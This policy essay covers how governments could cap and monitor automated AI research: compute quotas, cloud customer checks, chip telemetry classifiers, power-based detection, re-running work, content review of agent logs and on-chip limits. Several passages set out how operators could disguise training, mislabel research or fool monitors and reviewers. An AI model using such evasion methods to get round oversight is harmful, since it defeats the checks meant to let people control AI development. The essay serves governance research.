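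The alternative is to limit chips. *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work on the scenario, includes treaties that would restrict each country's stock or supply of AI chips. A participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* prefers a version of the deal that lets algorithmic research continue but slows it by heavily restricting compute, and guesses that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years. That guess depends on compute remaining a serious constraint on research, which the dispute over ρ leaves unresolved.

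| Cap | What it restricts best | Main way around it | If the cap fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used for research | Large experiments, or many small ones if the cap covers a whole industry | Methods that need few operations; sharing results between organisations | Research expands at once onto chips doing other work |
| Chips owned | Methods that need many chips at the same time | Running the same chips for longer; consumer hardware; renting | The developer first has to obtain more chips |
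| Share spent on capabilities research | The balance between research and other uses | Relabelling experiments; growing the total | Research expands at once, onto a stock that may have grown many times over |

Chan and colleagues propose a more selective approach, in which governments, data centre operators and AI companies prepare ways to pause specific automated research workloads. They warn that if these powers are badly designed, a government could abuse them by slowing every company except one it favours.

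An absolute limit on research operations, applied to all large developers, comes closest to reducing K in the formula. The limit would have to be severe to slow progress noticeably, since even a tenfold reduction would let a company like OpenAI run hundreds of large projects a year. For a limit meant to last several years, the government would also need to restrict the growth of chip stocks. Otherwise, each year the limit held would make a later failure more dangerous.

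## Can governments limit the computing power that runs AI researchers?

A cap on experiments limits what researchers can test. As AI systems take over the research, a government could also limit how many researchers a company has, because AI researchers need chips to run. The labour that a company gets from its inference compute is roughly

labour = copies × speed × hours

The amount of labour AI agents do depends on the number of copies at work, their speed compared with a person, and the hours they run each day. An agent that works at human speed around the clock does three eight-hour workdays every day. A company can get more of this labour by moving chips from serving customers to research, or by running more agents on the same chips.

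### How many agents fit on a company's chips

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and needs eight to run one copy of its best model. It can run 12,500 copies, and if each copy can serve 50 agents at once, the company has 625,000 agents. A quota that limited research agents to 10% of the chips would still allow 62,500 of them. Working at human speed around the clock, they would do 187,500 eight-hour workdays of research each day, far more than the staff of any AI company could do.

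The weakest assumption is that 50 agents can share each served model. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment in which nine agents worked on a safety research problem for a combined 800 hours. This cost about $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour. The agents closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with the 23% that two human researchers had closed in a week. At $2 per chip-hour, eight chips cost $16 an hour, so 50 agents sharing them would cost only 32 cents each an hour. The $18,000 may include experiments and a profit margin, but a 70-fold difference suggests that demanding research agents may need many more chips than the example assumes.

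| Agents per served model | Agents on 100,000 chips | Agents under a 10% quota | Chips needed for 30,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 625,000 | 62,500 | 4,800 |
| 5 | 62,500 | 6,250 | 48,000 |
| 1 | 12,500 | 1,250 | 240,000 |

### What companies have disclosed

The last column uses the best public figure for how many agents a company actually runs at once. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Anthropic has not published how many chips they ran on.

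That omission matters for anyone setting a quota. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or roughly three to four million H100-equivalents. That averages a little over a million each. For a company of that size, a 10% quota would allow more than 100,000 chips. The quota would have no effect on 30,000 agents if each served copy of the model could run 50 of them, but it would stop more than half of them if each agent needed its own copy.

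According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. That is about 25 hours of agent time, or one agent running around the clock for each researcher at work. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. In April the median was about $50, according to an OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools.

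By OpenAI's measure, a research organisation of 3,000 people would have about 3,000 agents running at once, a tenth of Anthropic's number. The companies probably count different things, since Anthropic includes engineering work and OpenAI leaves out some tools. Neither count measures how much useful research the agents do. At OpenAI, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

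Other leading developers do not appear to have published comparable figures. The RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic reporting on how much research AI systems do or how much compute goes to experiments those systems direct.

Even a review of a company's internal data may give the public little information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI assistance was responsible, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Such a speed-up would be expected if inference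 compute were replacing research staff. But ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted details about the cause of the speed-up, so outsiders cannot check how much inference it took.

### Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it

Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which just fits in the memory of eight H200 chips.

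A government can still slow a large automated laboratory, because the laboratory needs many thousands of chips that someone has to house, power and pay for. Under the example's assumptions, a group with 16 chips could run at most 100 agents, which would leave no chips for experiments. Those agents might find a useful algorithm, but they could not progress as fast as 62,500 agents of the same quality.

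Stopping every use of a model is much harder. Officials would have to find and monitor even small clusters, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because training leaves copies on many chips and nobody knows how to prove to another country that all of them are gone. Barnett therefore wants governments to prevent the training of any model that could automate AI research well enough to produce a catastrophically dangerous successor.

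To follow this advice, officials would have to recognise such a model before it existed, and Barnett concedes that nobody can do this reliably. Anthropic and OpenAI already use AI for much of their research, although both say that people still direct it. If a current model turned out to be capable enough, a quota could limit how many copies a large company ran but could not stop others from running a few.

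### What changes if each agent needs more compute

This asymmetry would be smaller if models needed far more inference to do their best work. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) examines a future in which developers improve performance mainly by letting models compute for longer on each task. If each task took 100 times as much inference, the chips that run 625,000 agents in the example could run only 6,250, and the quota would leave 625. The first AI systems as capable as people might also cost more than people do, which would give officials time to study them before companies could use them widely. Stolen weights would be worth less, because the thief would still have to pay for inference.

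The same shift would make chips harder to track, because inference can run at many sites and more companies can provide it. Ord therefore expects data centre monitoring, export controls and checks on cloud customers to become less effective.

His point about cost fits what OpenAI has disclosed. An employee who uses $7,000 of inference a day would use about $1.75 million in a year of 250 working days, as much as a very well-paid researcher might earn. But that money pays for many agents at once, and OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than the prices it charges.

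Efficiency gains are counteracting the scarcity Ord describes. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, partly because newer chips suit this work better. Although inference can spread to smaller sites, Barnett finds that the vast majority of AI computing capacity is still in relatively few large data centres.

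Ord also considers inference that developers use during training. A developer could let a model think for a long time, train a new model to give equally good answers without the long thinking, and repeat the process. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. It used search to choose better moves than it could without search, learned to predict those moves, and repeated the process from its improved level of play. Within three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

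Ord had seen no developer apply this method successfully to language models by October 2025. If it works, a company could greatly improve its best model without outsiders knowing, and he recommends requiring companies to disclose their current capabilities and near-term plans. Companies already appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before release, according to Fist and Khan of the think tank IFP. The method would also complicate a quota, because the same computation is both inference and a step in training.

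### Quotas on research inference

A quota should count chip-hours or operations rather than agents. If it counted agents, a company could comply by running fewer agents faster, or by giving each one more time to think. The quota would also have to shrink as efficiency improved. If efficiency improved 1.8-fold a year, a fixed amount of compute would support almost six times as much agent work after three years. A quota set as a share of a growing company's compute would loosen even faster.

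Developers can already measure most of what a quota would cover. At Anthropic, an automated monitor checks every action by the company's research and engineering agents before it happens, and OpenAI tracks how much inference each researcher uses. A data centre operator can see that chips are busy but usually not why, so an inspector would need access to the developer's logs.

A developer could hide research that exceeds its quota by classifying agents that improve its algorithms as product engineers, or the generation of training data as training. Much work also serves both purposes, since an agent that makes a model cheaper to serve helps customers and lets the company run more AI researchers. Regulators could avoid arguing over every project by counting all inference that no outside user requested as research. To hide research, the company would then need to invent customers, and auditors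 could compare its claimed customer use with bills and account records. Free services would be harder to check because they leave no bills.

Even a company that kept honest records might move the chips to other research. This happened at OpenAI in August 2026, after it introduced stricter security rules for Astra, then its most advanced model. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease, so by these figures the total fell by only about 2%. These were training workloads, but a company would have the same reason to reuse chips freed by an inference quota.

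Suppose a company divides its research chips equally between agents and experiments, and a quota cuts the agents' share tenfold. If the freed chips go to experiments, experiment compute rises 1.9-fold. Under the version of the research formula in which the pace is the square root of labour times experiment compute, research then slows 2.3-fold, compared with 3.2-fold if experiment compute stayed the same. A quota on all research compute would prevent the company from moving the freed chips to experiments. The company could then use them to serve customers, and it might have many customers waiting. According to a May 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

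### Checks on cloud customers

A company that had used up its quota could look for chips elsewhere. The example quota of 10,000 chips is less than 0.1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. "Know your customer" rules would require cloud providers to identify who rents their chips and report large customers to the government.

The provider knows who pays and how many chips they rent, but it has to rely on the customer's description of the work. A developer could present its research agents as coding assistants for a product team, rent through subsidiaries, or split its order among providers. If providers had to report only customers with more than 750 chips, the threshold in the US rule on foreign data centres, an order just below that limit could support about 4,700 agents. A developer already running the 62,500 agents that the quota allows could more than double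 that number with fourteen such orders. The checks would therefore have to identify common owners and add up their orders across providers.

The developer could also avoid renting chips by paying another company to run the agents. Checks would then have to cover companies that sell access to models as well as those that rent out hardware. The model sellers handle the requests themselves, so they might be able to use automated classifiers to recognise AI research.

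Barnett proposes limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to use cloud services instead. This would counteract the dispersal that Ord expects and bring more users under the checks, but universities and small companies would lose control over their own hardware. The proposal would not affect large developers that own their data centres.

### Reporting by purpose and priority for safety work

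Governments could introduce reporting on computing use before deciding on any quota. OpenAI says the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to its employees'. Such evaluators could check a company's report against records from the software that assigns jobs to chips. The reported chip-hours, including idle time, should equal the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period.

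The accounts of chip use would have to be very accurate. If a company with a million chips misreported 1% of its use, the error would cover 10,000 chips, enough to run all 62,500 agents in the example. A company with large businesses outside AI research could more easily attribute those chips to other work. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, but their frontier AI laboratories receive much less.

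A government could also reserve part of the research compute for safety work. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its AI research compute, and about 12% of its compute for AI-driven research, to safety. It considers these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

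Safety and capabilities research often overlap, so only someone who understands the projects can check the division between them. If safety work were exempt from the quota, a company could evade the whole limit by labelling its capabilities projects as safety work. Reserving a minimum share of the quota for safety work would be safer. With 62,500 agents and a 20% minimum, a company that mislabelled all its projects could divert 12,500 agents from safety work, but it would gain no additional agents.

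## Can monitoring chips reveal whether they are being used for AI research?

Any quota or reporting duty on research compute relies on the company's own records, so a government would want to check them against the chips. An inspector might try to establish four things, each harder to verify than the one before: where a chip is, how much it has computed, whether it was training a model or running one, and whether the work made AI more capable.

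Software-led acceleration depends on the fourth claim. Suppose a company moves 50,000 chips from serving customers to running AI systems that do research. The chips stay in the same building, perform about as many operations and still run a finished model. An inspector who could verify only the first three claims would not notice the change, even though the company might have multiplied its research labour. The company's experiments would register as training, but so would routine fine-tuning of a customer-service model.

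### Where a chip is and how much it has computed

The most practical way to locate a chip is to have a server at a known place send it a cryptographic challenge and time the reply. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, because no signal can travel faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that such a service would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

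The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, made location verification a condition for exporting advanced AI chips. Location verification would help officials notice smuggled chips, but they could not use it to detect whether a developer is improving its algorithms on chips it is allowed to own.

Ideally, an inspector would measure the amount of computation by reading a meter on the chip. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations and memory accesses, but those counters are designed for debugging, and an operator could tamper with them. Ansari found no working prototype of a secure meter.

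A power meter outside the chip avoids this problem, because every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a meter could miss. The energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the data and the voltage, so the inspector has to accept a range of readings as honest. An operator who does the declared work cheaply can spend the energy saved on something else:

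hidden work ≤ u × (e_high − e_low) / e_hidden

Here u is the share of the chip's capacity the declared work uses, e_high and e_low are the most and least energy a declared operation might need, and e_hidden is the least a hidden operation might need. If u is 0.5, a declared operation takes between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy, and a hidden one takes 0.8, then the operator could hide work equal to 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.8, or a quarter of the chip's capacity. The full calculation also allows for savings on overhead such as cooling and limits the hidden work to what fits in the chip's spare time.

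With values measured on Nvidia A100 chips, the bound was 1.16 times the chip's capacity in the worst case. It can exceed the chip's declared capacity because hidden work may use a faster number format than the one the operator used to declare it. If inspectors can impose strict conditions, including re-running the declared work themselves, the bound falls to 0.059 times capacity.

Even that leaves room for a lot of research. At a site with 100,000 chips, 0.059 of the capacity would equal 5,900 chips. At 50 agents per eight chips, they could run almost 37,000 AI researchers, more than Anthropic's 30,000.

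### Whether a chip is training a model or running one

Training and inference differ physically. Both involve a forward pass, in which the chip runs text through the model. In training, the chip then does a backward pass to work out how to adjust the weights. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so processing each word takes roughly three times as much energy as in inference. The chip then updates the weights, a step that depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic and causes a brief dip in power use.

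Early studies of such signals assumed that users were not trying to hide what they were running. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) gave researchers more than 17,000 recordings of processor use, memory use and temperature from labelled runs of ten kinds of neural network. Ansari reports that classifiers built on such data identified AI training with 95% accuracy.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether chip readings can reveal training that an operator is trying to hide. They recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic, once a second during about 1,400 runs. They used this data to build a random forest, a program in which hundreds of decision trees vote on whether the chip is training a model. In each of five rounds, they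 devised new ways to disguise training, then rebuilt the program with examples of those disguises included.

The classifier recognised every kind of disguise it had been built to detect. It averaged 95.2% against unfamiliar ones, but between 43% and 87% when the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Training spread over several chips was easier to detect, at 99.6% or better, partly because the chips have to exchange data in a recognisable pattern.

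False alarms matter as much as missed training. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the 30-second samples in which no training took place. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips doing permitted work would produce about 3,000 false alarms every 30 seconds. An inspector could wait for repeated alarms from the same chip, but this helps less if one kind of permitted work sets off the alarm every time.

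Rahman and Tajdari also assume that the readings are genuine, although the operator's own software supplies them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided relying on that software by clamping a probe around the power cables of an H200 chip. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other workloads, and their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which cut its speed by 28 to 69%.

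Both classifiers learn to recognize training, whereas *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that learns the workload an operator has declared and flags anything different. Kimpson built it from recordings of an H200's supply current during the declared work. The detector found all 188 periods of hidden training in a day of recordings, typically within three seconds.

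This detector's accuracy depends on the recordings of declared work. If inspectors forget to record one permitted job, the alarm sounds almost constantly while that job runs, which at least exposes the mistake. A dishonest operator can cause a worse failure by training a model during the recording, because the detector then misses later training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly test the detector by running training themselves.

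An alarm from Kimpson's detector means only that the work was undeclared. The detector suits a site that serves a few finished models, but a research cluster runs new code every day, and each new experiment could set off an alarm. AI agents doing research might never set one off, because they generate text in the same way as the agents the company has declared.

A single power meter could also monitor a whole building. In large training runs, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting training by tracking this rhythm as it drifts. In small training runs, the disguise that worked best against this method increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93 to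 267%.

| Study | Measurement | Main result | Disguised training | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip readings, once a second | 98.2% accuracy | 95.2% on average for unfamiliar disguises; 43–87% for the hardest | Nine types of chip, up to eight chips together |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current, 10 million samples a second | 97% accuracy | At least 99% for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or 98% with an added rule | One H200 |
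| Kimpson | Current, 200,000 samples a second | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of five-second samples | One H200 and one small model |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Site power, at least twice a second | 96% of training runs detected, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% within a day, with 0.1% false alarms | Simulated data centres |

The simulated data centres show why small experiments are a problem for a site-wide meter. One large job accounts for 90% of the peak power of the site's AI work, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The site that the method should clear has the same eight small jobs but runs inference in place of the large job, so the method is designed to treat small training runs as background noise.

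Each of the four small training runs has 1.25% of the peak power. On a site with 100,000 similar chips, that share would be about 1,250 chips, more than the 1,000 H100s that the median algorithmic innovation would need in 2028 if the trend in published research continues.

### What re-running the work can prove

Sensors can suggest that a chip was training, but an inspector may also want proof that a particular run happened as the developer described. Ansari summarises a 2023 proposal by Shavit for obtaining this proof. During training, software on the chip periodically saves copies of the model's weights. It also computes a short digital fingerprint of each copy, which the developer cannot later match to different weights. Inspectors then choose some of the chips and examine their logs. The developer supplies the training records, and the inspectors repeat parts of the run on a cluster that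 both sides trust to check whether they get the same weights.

Nobody has yet developed a protocol for this method that is both efficient and provably secure. It also works much better for large runs than for small ones. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for an undeclared run. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. To have the same chance of catching an experiment on eight chips, they would have to examine about 31,000.

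Inspectors could check declared inference in a similar way, by rerunning a sample of the requests on their own copy of the declared model and comparing the answers. They could not require exact matches, because models generate words partly at random and small differences in how chips do arithmetic can also change the answers.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, estimate how much variation is normal, so that inspectors can treat anything beyond it as suspicious. They designed the method to stop a thief from smuggling out a model's weights inside ordinary answers, and tested it on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. *DiFR* (2025) also addresses this variation.

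Such a check could confirm that the declared model produced the answers, which would stop a company from passing off training as inference. But a request to improve a training algorithm would pass the check as easily as a request for a recipe, so the inspector would have to read the requests to tell them apart.

### Reading the code and the agents' work

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help governments check compliance with limits on AI research. Scher expects most realistic definitions of restricted research to be hard to enforce by classifying chip activity. Three of his other proposals involve examining the content of the work, so they are better suited to the fourth claim.

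| Check | What the reviewer examines | What the inspector learns | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated code review | Code, experiment logs and research documents | Whether the code contains, for example, a new training method | Proving that the company submitted everything and that nobody manipulated the reviewer |
| Monitoring of inference content | Requests to models, their use of tools and their answers | Whether an agent is doing restricted research | Disguised requests; proving that the monitor sees all of them |
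| Review of large training runs | The code and algorithms used in the run | Whether the run uses a method that is new and relevant to frontier AI | Research on chips outside the monitoring system |

An AI system would do most of the reading. Human inspectors would receive a short finding and see the underlying material only if something looked wrong. AI companies already screen requests for other kinds of misuse, so Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to screen for AI research too. He thinks it would be much harder to convince an outsider that the screening covers everything.

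Reviewing large training runs could partly make up for the difficulty of detecting small experiments. A team might discover a better algorithm on a few chips that nobody monitors. To get the full benefit at the frontier, the team would have to use the algorithm in a large run, on a cluster that officials probably know about. The review would come after the discovery, but before the algorithm had produced a more powerful model.

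Automation may make the fourth claim easier to check. A human researcher can think through an idea without leaving a record, but an AI researcher needs inference for every step and exchanges text with other programs. Some records of this work already exist, since Anthropic monitors what its research agents do. Scher adds that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than similar monitoring of people.

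Scher proposes these checks but does not test them, and they would need to be very accurate. If a company ran 30,000 agents that each completed ten tasks a day, a reviewer that wrongly flagged 1% of the tasks would send 3,000 of them to human inspectors every day. Reviewing whole projects rather than single tasks would help, because the same code may serve customers in one project and AI research in another.

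A developer could use a few thousand of its past projects to test the reviewer. Experts would first sort the projects into AI research and other work, without seeing each other's answers. The developer would then add some research projects that a second team had tried to disguise, and an independent group would measure how many of them the reviewer missed. If the experts often disagreed about the ordinary projects, no reviewer could agree with all of them, and the government would need to define research more clearly before trying to improve the software.

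### How the checks fit together

Rahman and Tajdari place their work within a scheme by Baker and colleagues (2025), which describes six layers of verification for international AI agreements. One layer is monitoring built into chips. The scheme also draws on sensors outside the chip, taps on the network between chips, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers.

Adding layers of monitoring makes cheating harder if the layers fail for different reasons. In the worst cases above, a disguise escapes the site's power meter in 13% of day-long runs and the chip-level classifier 57% of the time. If the failures were independent, both would miss the same run about 7% of the time. The true figure could be much higher, because a disguise that hides training from one may also hide it from the other.

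Training detectors would not establish the purpose of the work, however many were used. To establish it, an agency supervising a domestic company would need two kinds of check. Physical measurements and re-runs would test whether the company had declared all of its computation, and content review would test what the declared computation was for. Content review alone would miss research that the company left out of its records, and even a perfect record of chip-hours would not show which jobs improved an algorithm.

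In practice, the company would register its chips and assign every chip-hour to a job. Inspectors would compare the total with the power data, re-run a random sample of jobs and give the code and agent logs to an automated reviewer. Most of this needs the company's cooperation, which a law could require but sensors alone could not replace.

### Functions built into the chip

Governments could rely less on the operator if the chips themselves produced trustworthy records or enforced limits. The table shows how developed each idea was by late 2026.

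| Mechanism | What it would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Show that a chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Prototype stage for software versions |
| Usage metering | Count operations in a way the operator cannot alter | Proposal; chips have ordinary counters |
| Offline licensing | Slow or stop a chip when its licence runs out | Proposal |
| Trusted execution | Protect a job from interference and certify which software ran | Deployed to protect customers' data; proposal for regulation |
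| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Record what a chip does and enforce changeable rules | Proposal |
| Dynamic throttling | Slow AI work by degrees while the chip is running | Proposal tested in simulation |

Metering and licensing can share the same hardware. In one design that Ansari describes, each chip contains up to 10,000 small security blocks, and each block has an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block disables part of the chip until a regulator sends a new signed licence. Together, the blocks would need up to 400 million transistors, about half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100. In another design, a chip without a valid licence would run at 1% of its normal performance.

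Trusted execution relies on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into the chip. The chip checks its basic software when it starts, then signs a statement about what it has loaded. Customers use this to keep a cloud provider from reading their data. According to Ansari, the version on the H100 does not yet support work that spans several chips, although Nvidia has said it plans to add this. A certified list of software would also not be enough for an inspector, because the same model can run a customer-service agent or an AI researcher depending only on its instructions.

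Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would put a second processor alongside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case, where it would control all data going in and out. The second processor could record how much the chip computed and which data it used for training, and could certify that certain operations never took place. Ansari reports that the designers are confident some version would work, but expect strong physical security to take several years.

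Rival governments would have to trust the second processor before relying on it. In *Part III* of a series on flexHEGs, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that an international body could oversee production and examine about one finished device in a thousand. If a manufacturer slipped in 1,000 sabotaged devices, inspectors would have about a 63% chance of examining at least one. With ten sabotaged devices, the chance would be 1%. They note that a few compromised chips would be enough to break rules on how people use a model, whereas breaking rules on model development would take many.

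The newest proposal limits a chip's performance, but detecting how the chip is used would require other methods. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated an A100 chip running language models and restricted parts of its memory system. Cutting one shared memory store to an eighth of its capacity slowed the reading of prompts by up to 80% but barely affected the writing of answers. Making the same store eight times slower to respond mainly slowed the writing of answers. The changes took effect within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a thousandth of a second.

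Throttling would let officials slow suspected AI research during an investigation without shutting down the whole chip. But a slower memory store affects customer service and AI research alike, so the government would still need content review to decide which chips to throttle and when.

### Old chips and scattered clusters

New hardware functions would arrive slowly. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use, while a software-led acceleration might complete one cycle of improvement in about three months. Only functions that existing chips can run as software, such as location checks, could be ready at short notice.

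Chips sold before any requirement took effect would remain a gap in monitoring. If the world's stock of AI compute grew 2.5-fold a year and every new chip had the required functions, old chips would make up 40% of the stock after one year and about 6% after three. But a small share of the stock can still be a large number of chips. The world had more than ten million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 1% of those could run hundreds of thousands of AI researchers if 50 agents could share each copy of a model. A registry could track where the old chips were, but their owners would still have to open their records to inspectors.

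Developers can also spread training across several sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP, by the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than a thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, but comparable to the compute used in the experiments behind several of the algorithmic innovations published in 2024.

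Splitting a training run across sites weakens both physical and administrative checks. A power meter at one site would measure only part of the run, and a cloud provider would see only one customer's order. Ansari reports that classifiers become less accurate when training is divided among providers. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument that regulators could still detect such a run by combining reports, but only if each provider could reliably recognise training on its own chips. Small independent experiments would be even harder to connect, because the sites would not need to exchange data while the experiments ran.

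Officials who do not know about a cluster have little hope of learning from outside what kind of AI work it does. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and has no power signature that sets it apart from other industrial users. The distinctive data traffic of a training run stays on the site's internal network.

### The cost to secrecy and privacy

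Checks that reveal more about what chips are being used for also tend to expose more of the work itself. A location check reveals very little, and the nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari used contain no code, weights or customer data. A reviewer that reads all requests and research code would have access to private conversations and a company's most valuable methods. Anyone who broke into it might obtain the algorithms that a government wanted to keep from spreading.

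Even physical sensors can expose confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of neural networks, and others that reconstructed users' text from the pattern of activity inside a model. A company could reasonably suspect that an inspector's probe was also being used for espionage. A probe that sampled less often might reduce this risk, and Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 as many samples.

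The usual proposal for content review is to keep the reviewer inside the company's data centre and release only its findings. Outside experts could inspect the reviewer's software beforehand, and trusted execution could certify that the company had not changed it. Scher warns that governments could still misuse such a system to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. Limiting which findings can be reported would reduce that danger, but it would also make it easier for a company to describe its AI research as something else.

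## How much warning would governments get before AI progress accelerates?

Inspections, sensors and content review take time to set up, so a government that waits for signs of acceleration may have to act with whatever it already has. Its warning time is the time between the first reliable sign and the point when action would be too late. Hardware-led acceleration gives plenty of warning because developers have to order chips, sign power contracts and put up buildings. With software-led acceleration, the first visible sign might be a model that the developer finished months earlier.

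### Construction is slow and public

Builders broke ground on the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, in June 2024, and Oracle began installing the first racks of Nvidia chips for OpenAI about a year later. xAI was much faster. It says it turned a disused factory in Memphis into a cluster of 100,000 chips in 122 days in 2024, then doubled the cluster in another 92. Even at that speed, the chip supplier and the power company have to know about the project before it opens, and satellites can photograph the site. Neighbours find out too, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition got at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

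A company can use a software gain much sooner. A better way of running models takes effect as soon as engineers install it. A better training method takes longer to take effect because the company must first train a new model, which Forethought estimates takes about three months. Neither needs a permit or a purchase. A company can also move chips to other work within a week, as OpenAI did in August.

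Companies appear to use new models internally before releasing them. Suppose outsiders learn of each model three months after the company's researchers start using it. If internal progress became three times as fast, outsiders would be behind by what used to be nine months of progress, rather than three. Forethought estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the gain they miss would rise from 1.8-fold to 5.6-fold.

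The table adds a deadline by assuming that a dangerous capability is three years away at the old pace. It also assumes that officials recognise the acceleration as soon as the three-month delay ends.

| Speed-up | Progress outsiders miss, at the old pace | Time until the capability arrives | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 36 months | 33 months |
| 3-fold | 9 months | 12 months | 9 months |
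| 10-fold | 30 months | 3.6 months | About 18 days |

A legislature might manage to pass an emergency law in nine months. In 18 days, officials could only use powers they already had.

### How fast software alone might go

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) gives the most detailed public estimate of the possible speed-up. Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after a company fully automates its AI research, defined as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This increases research labour 900-fold. The AI systems improve AI software while the stock of chips stays the same.

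The simulation draws four inputs at random, many times over.

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2- to 32-fold | 8-fold |
| Doublings of software per doubling of research labour (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room left before software reaches its limits, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 to 16 | 11 |
| Doublings of the research pace per doubling of AI researchers working in parallel (p) | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

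Software "doubles" here when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, or when the copies improve by an equally useful amount. Forethought assumes that this recently took three months. An eightfold speed-up would cut it to about 11 days, and each doubling would then take

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. At the median values this is 0.97, so each doubling is about 3% faster than the last. If r is 0.6 instead, each one takes 15% longer. Forethought also lowers r steadily as software approaches its limits. Starting from 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the distance, and progress then begins to slow.

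Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress will be compressed into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years will be. For comparison, getting from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT took three years. They put the chance of three years' progress in four months at about 40%, and of ten years' progress in four months at about 10%.

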